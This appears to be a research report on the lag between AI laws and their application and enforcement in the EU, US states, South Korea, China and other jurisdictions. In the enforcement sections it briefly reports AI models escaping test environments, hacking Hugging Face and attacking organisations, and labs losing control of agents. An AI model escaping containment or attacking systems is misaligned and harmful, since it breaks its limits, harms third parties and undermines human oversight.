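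The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the Act it amended. Caroli argues that the Commission could have proposed the new dates separately and had them approved in as little as a couple of months. Because the Commission tied the dates to a larger package, companies had to wait until the negotiators' provisional deal of 7 May 2026 for a reasonably firm sign that the August duties would not bind them.

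### A repair, or time bought?

Those who see the postponement as a repair can point out that on 2 August 2026, the original start date, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard and the Commission had listed none. Freshfields, a law firm, calls that date "practically challenging" for this reason. Danish Standards, whose staff run the standards committee's secretariat, describes the postponement as a way to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements start. Danish Standards isn't neutral, since its own committee was late, but nobody seriously disputes the dates.

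Raposo (2026) makes the clearest case for the other reading in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She considers most of the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time. She wants it to fix overregulation, especially the heavy demands on high-risk systems. The law firm Noerr (2026) similarly complains that the amendments give businesses too little relief. Some civil society groups object for the opposite reason. According to Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they see the Omnibus as a retreat from consumer and human rights. So critics who agree that the EU wasted the extra time may want it used in contradictory ways.

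"Without fixing the law" is also a slight exaggeration. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category, and moved AI in machinery largely under separate machinery rules. It left the requirements for high-risk systems and the process that produces the standards mostly unchanged.

Late standards could again leave companies little time to prepare. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027. EN 18286 then took 94 days to go from adoption to listing. If the others take as long, companies will get them in July 2027 and have about five months to apply them, instead of the 15 months originally planned. The Commission was drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards were late. It had mentioned "alternative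 solutions" in April 2025, but had none ready in time to keep the August 2026 date.

Late standards weren't the only motive for the delay. The Commission set out its programme to cut regulatory burdens in February 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), two months before the standards missed their first deadline. The programme didn't single out the high-risk dates, but it strongly suggests that some pressure for a delay would have remained even if the standards had been on time.

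The postponement also lets more products qualify for the exemption for older systems. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original cut-off was August 2026. With the extra 16 months, a company can launch a new CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and stay exempt indefinitely. It is unclear how many systems will stay exempt, because companies often redesign AI products and a significant redesign ends the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

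On balance, the original deadline was unworkable and the EU was right to move it. But the Omnibus did more to fix the deadline than to fix the causes of the delay. Whether the extra time was useful will depend on how many standards the Commission has listed by December 2027.

### A late code that did not delay the law

The duties for general-purpose models began on time, even though their supporting document was late too. That document is a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show that they follow the Act. The Act required it by 2 May 2025 (*European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice Ahead of August 2025*, 2025), but the Commission received the final version on 10 July, 69 days late (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Companies had 23 days to read it before the duties applied on 2 August, instead of the planned 92.

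Several differences could explain why the date held. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with comments from over 1,000 stakeholders, and didn't need agreement among national standards bodies. The code was only briefly delayed and existed before the duties started. The duties also affected few companies, and the Commission couldn't enforce them against new models for another year, which made a rushed start easier to tolerate.

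The code is a weaker tool than a standard because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the lag for those standards hasn't started and nobody has missed a deadline.

### Other laws on the same milestones

The table below dates every law by the same rules. The starting point is the first public version that contained the main duties, or the first official promise if there was never a bill. Adoption is the final legislative vote, except in China, where government agencies issued the rules themselves. The date of application is the one in force on 6 December 2026. For amended laws, the adoption column shows the vote on the original text.

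| Law | Announced | Adopted | Applies from | Months to adoption | Months from adoption to application | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | May 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 37 | 42 | 79 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | May 2024 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
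| Colorado, AI Act and its replacement | April 2024 | May 2024 | 1 January 2027 | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| California, SB 53 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| China, labelling rules for AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | never | never | none | none | bill lapsed after 31 |
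| UK, promised AI bill | July 2024 | not yet | not yet | more than 28 | none | more than 28 |

**South Korea's** AI Basic Act supports the AI industry and imposes safety duties, including labeling AI-generated content and managing the risks of "high-impact" systems. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, after a committee had merged 19 bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 as planned. The process took longer than the table suggests, because members had proposed AI bills since 2020, and those lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Counting from 2020, the lag is about five and a half years, longer than for the EU's first bans.

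**Colorado** was the quickest to adopt a law but among the slowest to apply one. Its legislature passed SB 24-205 in four weeks in spring 2024. The Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems don't discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with open reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it applied. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the Act with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The original duty of reasonable care therefore never applied, and the 33 months in the table run to the start of a different set of duties.

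**California's** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. How long it took to become binding depends heavily on the starting date. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, 12 months before it took effect, but added the main transparency duties only on 9 July, which gives a lag of six months. The lag is 23 months if SB 53 is treated as a continuation of SB 1047, his earlier bill on frontier models, which dates from February 2024 and which the governor vetoed that September. The wait after adoption was short partly because most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year unless lawmakers choose otherwise.

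New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law and set the start date at 1 January 2027. The dispute over content lengthened the lag by delaying both the signature and the start date.

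**China's** labelling rules require visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 14 September 2024 and, with three other agencies, the final rules on 14 March 2025. A mandatory technical standard was published with the final rules, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies therefore had the technical details almost six months before they had to comply. The EU had planned to provide technical details in advance for high-risk systems too, but failed to do so. China's task was much smaller, since labelling is one technical problem and rules from 2022 already required labels on some synthetic content.

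### Bills that never became law

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, and critics objected that it left central terms for later regulations to define. The bill was still in committee 935 days later, on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills. The EU AI Act was also still a bill 935 days after it was proposed, with the final deal about a month away, so an observer in 2024 could not have told from elapsed time alone that one would succeed and the other fail.

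The UK government said in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. No such law existed 872 days later. The speech, like the White House's early mention of an executive order in 2023, included no specific duty, so it is better recorded as an announced intention than as the start of a lag.

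The EU also has a proposed AI law that never took effect. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people to win compensation for harm that AI systems cause. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A comparison that includes only the AI Act therefore makes the EU's record look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out a proposal that the Commission gave up on after nearly two and a half years.

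In the dataset, these cases need an end date, a reason, and a link to any successor. Without the links, SB 1047 counts as a failure and SB 53 as a six-month success, although the two bills have the same sponsor and overlapping aims.

### What separates fast laws from slow ones

The most reliable comparison is between duties within the EU AI Act, because they share the same legislature, negotiations and date of entry into force. The first bans applied six months after that date and the duties for general-purpose models after 12 months, while the stand-alone high-risk duties will apply after 40. Companies can obey a ban by not selling something, but to meet the high-risk requirements they need technical specifications and, in some cases, an assessment by an approved outside body. Duties that depend on more work by other organisations take longer to apply, and more can go wrong before they do.

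When legislators postponed the high-risk duties in the Omnibus, they also added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, 378 days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The ban's own lag is shorter, because the Commission's proposal didn't include it. So EU institutions can move quickly when a duty is narrow and few politicians want to defend the conduct it prohibits.

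Differences between countries are harder to interpret. China's agencies could issue rules without a parliamentary vote, which probably saved time, but the rules were also narrow and a standard was ready. Any of these features could account for the 12 months. California regulated a handful of large developers, several of which had already published safety frameworks and so had less work left to do. Colorado's original Act covered employers, lenders, schools and hospitals across the state, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. Far more organisations therefore had a reason to ask for a delay.

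A long preparation period may make postponement more likely. Colorado originally left 21 months between adoption and application, and the EU left 26 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Both later postponed the start date. The South Korean, Californian and Chinese rules, the EU's first bans and its duties for general-purpose models had gaps of 14 months or less, and all five started on schedule. A distant start date may give opponents time to organise and allow the political mood to change. Or legislators may give the longest preparation periods to the most difficult duties, which are the most likely to be delayed anyway.

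If two of those seven duties had been postponed at random, they would have been the two with the longest gaps one time in 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the seven belong to a single law and the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. New York also doesn't fit the pattern, because its original timetable was short and politicians lengthened it before the law took effect.

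The measured lag can depend as much on the starting date chosen as on the country. Changing that date moves South Korea's lag from 20 months to more than five years and California's from six months to 23, shifts larger than many of the gaps between countries in the table. The safest lesson for a legislator drafting a bill therefore comes from within the EU AI Act, and it is to finish the technical standards before setting the date when duties take effect, or to write duties that companies can meet without those standards.

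## How long after a law applies is it enforced and obeyed?

Companies must obey a law from its date of application, but regulators often can't or don't act on a breach until much later. The EU left exactly a year between the first duties for general-purpose AI models and the power to fine the companies that make them. South Korea promised companies at least a year without fines. New York City could fine employers from the first day of its law on hiring algorithms, but more than two years later state auditors judged its enforcement "ineffective".

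Some companies comply with a law before it applies, and others wait until somebody is fined. A company that quietly breaks a law can also look, from outside, exactly like one the law doesn't cover.

### What enforcement needs

Before a regulator can fine anyone, legislators have to designate it and give it the power to demand documents and impose penalties. The regulator has to hire people who can assess AI systems. Officials then have to identify a particular company through a complaint, an incident report or an inspection, gather evidence, hear the company's reply and reach a decision.

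Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national "market surveillance authorities" enforce most of the other rules, including the bans and the high-risk duties. The Commission set up the AI Office in February 2024, well before it had any duties to enforce. The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed that deadline.

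The law firm DLA Piper described the position in seven states in autumn 2025:

- Ireland had designated 15 authorities.
- Italy assigned the roles in a law that took effect on 10 October, 69 days after the deadline, and still had to notify the Commission formally.
- Germany's draft law was dated 11 September, already 40 days late. The agency it would put in charge had opened a help desk for companies but had no official powers.
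- France was waiting for its parliament to approve a long list of sector regulators.
- The Netherlands had not formally appointed the authorities it was expected to choose.
- Belgium had named only the bodies that protect fundamental rights.
- Spain is unclear. The firm's text describes the country as behind on the deadline, while its table lists a lead agency and 21 supporting authorities as designated.

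Five of the seven states had clearly missed the deadline. Luxembourg and Poland, which the firm covered more briefly, had only reached the bill stage, and Hungary, Czechia, Romania and Bulgaria were still drafting or consulting. At least seven of the 27 states were therefore late, and probably eleven or more.

Some of the late states have probably acted since, but these delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in mid-2026. A dataset should have one row per state, with the date on which it formally notified the Commission. If a state had not done so by 6 December 2026, its slippage should be recorded as "more than 491 days". An agency named in a draft law can't open a case, so counting states that have only announced their choice would make the EU look readier than it is.

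### A year of duties without fines

The AI Office had the opposite problem, because it existed before it had its powers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless a clause sets another date. One clause started the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but no clause did the same for the articles that let the office investigate. The Act also expressly excluded fines on model providers from the early start.

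The law firm was correcting the mistaken claim, made in Commission guidelines and repeated in many reports, that the rules on enforcement and penalties applied from 2 August 2025. An analyst who used that date would have recorded the power to fine a year too early. On the firm's reading, national authorities also couldn't investigate breaches of the first bans until August 2026, 546 days after companies had to start obeying them.

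There is a reasonable case for a gap like this, since a new regulator needs time to set up and companies honestly trying to follow an unfamiliar rule can ask questions without fearing a fine. But nobody outside the companies could compel them to show what they were doing during that year, when they released several generations of models.

### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after the first incidents that seemed to require them. OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing.

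On 14 October, 73 days after the powers began, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, but as of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December but might slip to January.

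The first official step therefore came at most 73 days after the powers took effect. No formal case had been opened 126 days after the powers took effect, or 491 days after the duties began to apply. A dataset built from October's headlines would wrongly list that case as already open.

The Commission may also have no case to bring. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' models were in testing when they broke out. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Act does not cover them, the Commission could have a named authority, staff, powers and two public incidents, and still be unable to impose a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales.

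### New York City's hiring law

The best-measured case involves a much simpler kind of AI. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people who apply for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A city council member sponsored the law in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. After two delays, it took effect on 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

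#### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the most careful attempt to find out which employers obeyed the law. Researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked every document the students found and emailed the employers to ask about any the students had missed. The 26 replies produced two more audits.

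Of the employers, 18 (5%) had published an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had done both. The result was similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can know that. An employer with no published audit might:

1. not use a hiring tool at all;
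2. use one without having heard of the law;
3. have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
4. still be looking for an auditor;
5. have a finished audit and be keeping it secret;
6. have an audit and send its notices by email or post, where the students couldn't see them;
7. have put the documents somewhere nobody can find them.

Only some of these are breaches. The third is especially hard to check, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use the result. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

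The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that obey but not the ones that don't, "null compliance". In a study of lags, an employer with no audit isn't a censored case in the usual sense, because it may never have had anything to implement.

The 5% figure could be too low or too high. Students may have missed documents, but the researchers drew their sample from a pool that included employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the rate.

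Most of the visible compliance came early. The researchers found audits from 14 employers within a month of the law taking effect. More than a year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed only 25 companies. The two counts used different methods, but they show no sign of a slow, steady rise toward full compliance.

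One reason may be that obeying the law can be riskier than ignoring it. Auditors report an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. US employment regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing it, but this gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were under 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more.

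#### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, 29 months after the law took effect, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025.

The agency mostly waited for complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of those calls never reached the agency. The hotline directed one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how employers behaved.

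City officials reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the bias auditors' independence and the quality of the data. They attributed the difference partly to city officials not using their agency's enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

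Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the agency examined companies that had at least tried to comply and skipped those that had published nothing. An employer could reasonably conclude that posting an audit was the surest way to attract an inspection.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that state auditors found proactive enforcement to be allowed but rare. The accounts may be compatible, since officials can read a public website without the power to demand an employer's private files.

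The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had listed. Without those steps, it has little basis for judging whether non-compliance is widespread.

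### California's first year

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. A first public allegation followed within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Breaking such a framework can violate SB 53.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not confirm or rule out an investigation. Penalties under SB 53 can reach millions of dollars.

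The Hugging Face hack in July looked like a much clearer test, but the state said the hack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after it announced the Hugging Face hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the claims as violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance. Bonta is seeking the surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the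 company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A dataset should record this suit as the first enforcement of SB 53 only if the complaint pleads a breach of that law, and news reports aren't enough to establish that. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so lawyers can use it to pursue breaches of other statutes. The case does show that a prosecutor with old, general powers can move faster than one waiting for a new AI law to fit the facts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats SB 53 as still at the start of implementation. Singer and colleagues list some large choices that California has yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort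 incident reports.

### Grace periods

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year and would advise companies instead. On 6 December, 318 days after the law took effect, the absence of fines therefore did not show whether companies were obeying it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the end of the grace period may not matter much to large companies.

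When a law has a grace period, a dataset needs both the date the law applies and the date fines become possible. South Korea's lag from application to a first fine is sure to exceed a year, however strict its officials are, while its lag from the day fines become possible hasn't started. Counting from application better describes what the public experiences, but it is a less fair test of the regulator, which can't issue fines during the grace period.

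| Law | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 5 July 2023 | 5 July 2023 | Enforcement rare; critical state audit in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Information requests sent; no formal case |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | One public allegation; no known penalty |
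| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest | Grace period |

### Is the first fine a fair milestone?

The first fine is a useful milestone because it has a date, officials announce it, other companies notice it, and it shows that every earlier step works. But a fine can happen only if somebody breaks the law, so a law that everyone obeys would never reach this milestone.

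A law can change conduct without fines. One employer told the New York researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city because of Local Law 144. This change left no audit, notice or penalty, so in the students' count the employer would look the same as one that ignored the law.

A little arithmetic shows how little the number of fines reveals by itself:

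fines = companies covered × share in breach × share of breaches found × share of those fined

Suppose two cities each have 200 covered companies and fine half of the offenders they find. In the first city, half the companies break the law and inspectors find one breach in 17, the rate New York's review would imply if all 17 potential violations were real. In the second, 3% break the law and inspectors find every case. Both cities impose about three fines, but the first has 100 offenders and the second has six.

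A better milestone is the first completed investigation, whether it ends in a fine, an order or a finding that the company did nothing wrong. It shows that the regulator can do its job even if the company has complied with the law. One weakness is that regulators publicise fines far more readily than clearances.

### Measuring the regulator

People who want a more informative measure than the number of fines have proposed tracking things such as how fast regulators investigate, how many breaches they act on, how late their guidance is and whether they have enough staff. Banking supervisors already turn a vague aim like "safe banks" into numbers that an auditor can check, but AI regulation has no agreed equivalent.

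Investigation speed is the easiest to calculate. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. California served its subpoena 71 days later and sued after 118 days. The Commission's information requests became public after 85 days, and it had opened no formal case after 138 days. The comparison slightly favors California, because the Commission had no powers for the first 12 days, while California could use statutes that had existed for decades.

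Speed also depends on the company under investigation. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, Bonta could sue quickly partly because waiting for documents was no longer useful. A regulator can also look fast by closing cases after a superficial review, roughly as New York's agency did with its 32 companies.

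The enforcement ratio, meaning the share of breaches that lead to action, is more revealing, but the total number of breaches is rarely known. If New York's agency acted on the one problem it found, its ratio would be 100% by its own count but about 6% by the state auditors' count. The agency could keep its own figure at 100% by looking less carefully. Complaints are no better as a denominator when three out of four test calls don't reach the right place.

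Company disclosures have the same defect. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. By those figures, an outsider calculating a ratio from the public list would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

The New York figures were useful because a second inspector, with no stake in the answer, checked the same companies. This check is fairly easy to copy. A state auditor or a university could draw a random sample of the companies that a law might cover, including those that have published nothing, and repeat the check every year. The inspector would need the legal power to ask whether each company uses the technology. That power is politically difficult to get, but without it the check would run into null compliance again.

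## How reliably do governments carry out AI orders addressed to themselves?

US presidents have signed several orders that give federal agencies long lists of AI tasks, and the agencies' record of completing them is uneven. Outside researchers could confirm that agencies had completed only about a quarter of the tasks set in 2019 and 2020, but they could confirm most of those due in the first six months of President Biden's 2023 order. In 2026, under President Trump, agencies missed three deadlines in March, then met or nearly met two in the summer.

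An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It is good evidence about lags because one order can contain dozens of tasks, often with a named agency and a deadline. All the tasks are announced on the day the order is signed, so an analyst can count how many were completed instead of relying on a single law. Most of them need no vote in Congress or action by a company, so delays usually originate within the executive branch.

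### The orders of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched the texts line by line for every instruction that an agency "shall" do something and identified 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence on each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous.

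The researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16%, and the researchers couldn't determine the status of the remaining 58%. (The paper gives the first figure as 11 of 45, but 12 would fit both the percentage and the total.) Some of the finished work was very late. For example, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months after its deadline.

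The headline figure is hard to use because it is uncertain whether 58% of the tasks were completed. An agency told to treat AI as a research priority may do so without publishing anything, and many of the instructions didn't require publication. If agencies had completed all the uncertain tasks, the completion rate would be 84%, so the study supports a range of 27% to 84%.

Compliance is easier to check when an order requires agencies to publish a document. US agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to post a plan for regulating AI. Of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought the requirement probably covered, five had posted one by November 2022. That count includes both the Department of Energy's plan, which had "None" written in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services' plan, which listed 11 statutes that the department could use to regulate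 AI.

Agencies also had to publish yearly inventories of their own AI uses, and 168 of 220 had no inventory. Many of those might use no AI at all, the same problem that made New York's hiring law hard to measure, so the researchers also checked 49 agencies that an earlier federal report had identified as using AI. Of these, 23 (47%) had no inventory. Even published inventories had gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's left out the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travellers, although the agency runs a public website about it.

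After the researchers released these findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. The timing suggests that criticism prompted some of them to act, though the paper doesn't establish that.

### Three counts of President Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), including Lawrence and Ho, split it into 150 requirements and tracked each one (*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, separately checked a small part of the order.

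| Point reached | Who counted | Tasks in the count | Judged complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, January 2024 | White House | 21 | 21 |
| 90 days, January 2024 | Stanford HAI | 21 | 11 |
| 180 days, April 2024 | White House | 69 | 69 |
| 180 days, April 2024 | Stanford HAI | 69 | 49 |
| June 2024 | GAO | 13 | 13 |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) found solid public evidence of completion for 11 of the 21 requirements. Another eight were in progress, and the remaining two had no conclusive evidence beyond the White House's own statement. The completion rate for these 21 tasks is therefore 100% if the analyst accepts the White House's statement, 90% if partial progress counts, and 52% if only tasks with solid public evidence of full completion count.

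Most of the disagreement is over whether an order counts as finished when the duty it creates begins, or only once there is evidence that the duty is working. Biden directed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The White House marked this as done in January 2024, when Commerce began using an existing defence-production law to demand the reports. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" in its line-by-line tracker, because Commerce hadn't said which companies had to report and would need to keep collecting the information.

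A task can be complete before the safety measure it concerns takes effect. Commerce had 90 days to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report when foreign customers train powerful models. It published a draft in January 2024, and the White House counted the task as complete, which was fair because the order required only a proposal. But the draft did not bind cloud companies, so the safety measure had reached only the first milestone of any regulation.

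The perfect score in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is compatible with Stanford's lower one. GAO picked 13 management and hiring requirements from an order that it says contains more than 100. Tasks like these tend to leave clear records, and GAO can ask agencies for internal documents, which the Stanford team couldn't do. GAO's score is therefore good evidence that agencies completed those 13 tasks, but only weak evidence about the order's other requirements.

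Agencies probably did get better, but the rise from 27% in the earlier study to 71% at day 180 exaggerates by how much. Lawrence and colleagues counted every requirement, including vague ones without deadlines. The 71% covers only tasks that had fallen due and that the White House said were complete.

Stanford last updated the status of the tasks on 18 June 2024, 232 days after the order was signed. Some of the most substantial work, including guidelines for testing dangerous models, wasn't due until 26 July. For many of these later tasks, the main public record is the White House's own reporting.

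### What revocation did to the tasks

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Agencies no longer had to finish the remaining work, and Stanford closed its tracker. The revocation didn't automatically undo finished work. Three days later Trump signed another order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) directing officials to review every policy, regulation and other action agencies had taken under Biden's order.

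What happened next varied. The government's model-testing body survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce. OMB's guidance on how agencies should use AI did not. That guidance has an unusually complete history:

- The AI in Government Act required it by October 2021.
- It still didn't exist in December 2023, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, the day it was due under Biden's order and about 29 months after the Act's deadline.
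- OMB replaced it in 2025 with two new memoranda, which GAO describes as intended to speed up agencies' use and purchase of AI.

A dataset that records only "completed, March 2024" would miss both the long delay before that date and the short time the measure lasted afterwards. Finished tasks need an end date as well as a completion date. Unfinished tasks can be recorded like Canada's lapsed bill, with 20 January 2025 as their end date.

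### Deadlines under President Trump

The table covers the main dated tasks in Trump's AI orders for which there is some public record, along with the task force's 120-day clock.

| Task | Set in | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI action plan | January 2025 | 22 July 2025 | Released in July 2025 |
| Trade commission statement on state AI laws | December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | Not done or announced by 24 April |
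| Commerce review of state AI laws | December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | Not done or announced by 24 April |
| Commerce conditions on broadband funds | December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | Not done or announced by 24 April |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse | June 2026 | 2 July 2026 | Launch announced 14 July |
| Voluntary framework for testing models | June 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Finished on time, per the White House; unpublished |
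| Super Intelligence Force's 120 days | October 2026 | 12 February 2027 | Still running |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the three missed March deadlines when the tasks were 44 days late. Trump had given agencies these tasks as part of a campaign against state AI laws. One task would have withheld some of about $21 billion in broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*. The delays are evidence of whether agencies meet a president's deadlines, although none of the tasks is a safety measure and people who want strict state laws may welcome the delays.

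The June order concerns safety more directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, set eight dated tasks, five due in 30 days and three in 60. Nobody could check whether some of them had been done. For example, two required officials to "prioritize" the cyber defence of government systems by "taking appropriate and expeditious action", which an official could claim to have done at any time.

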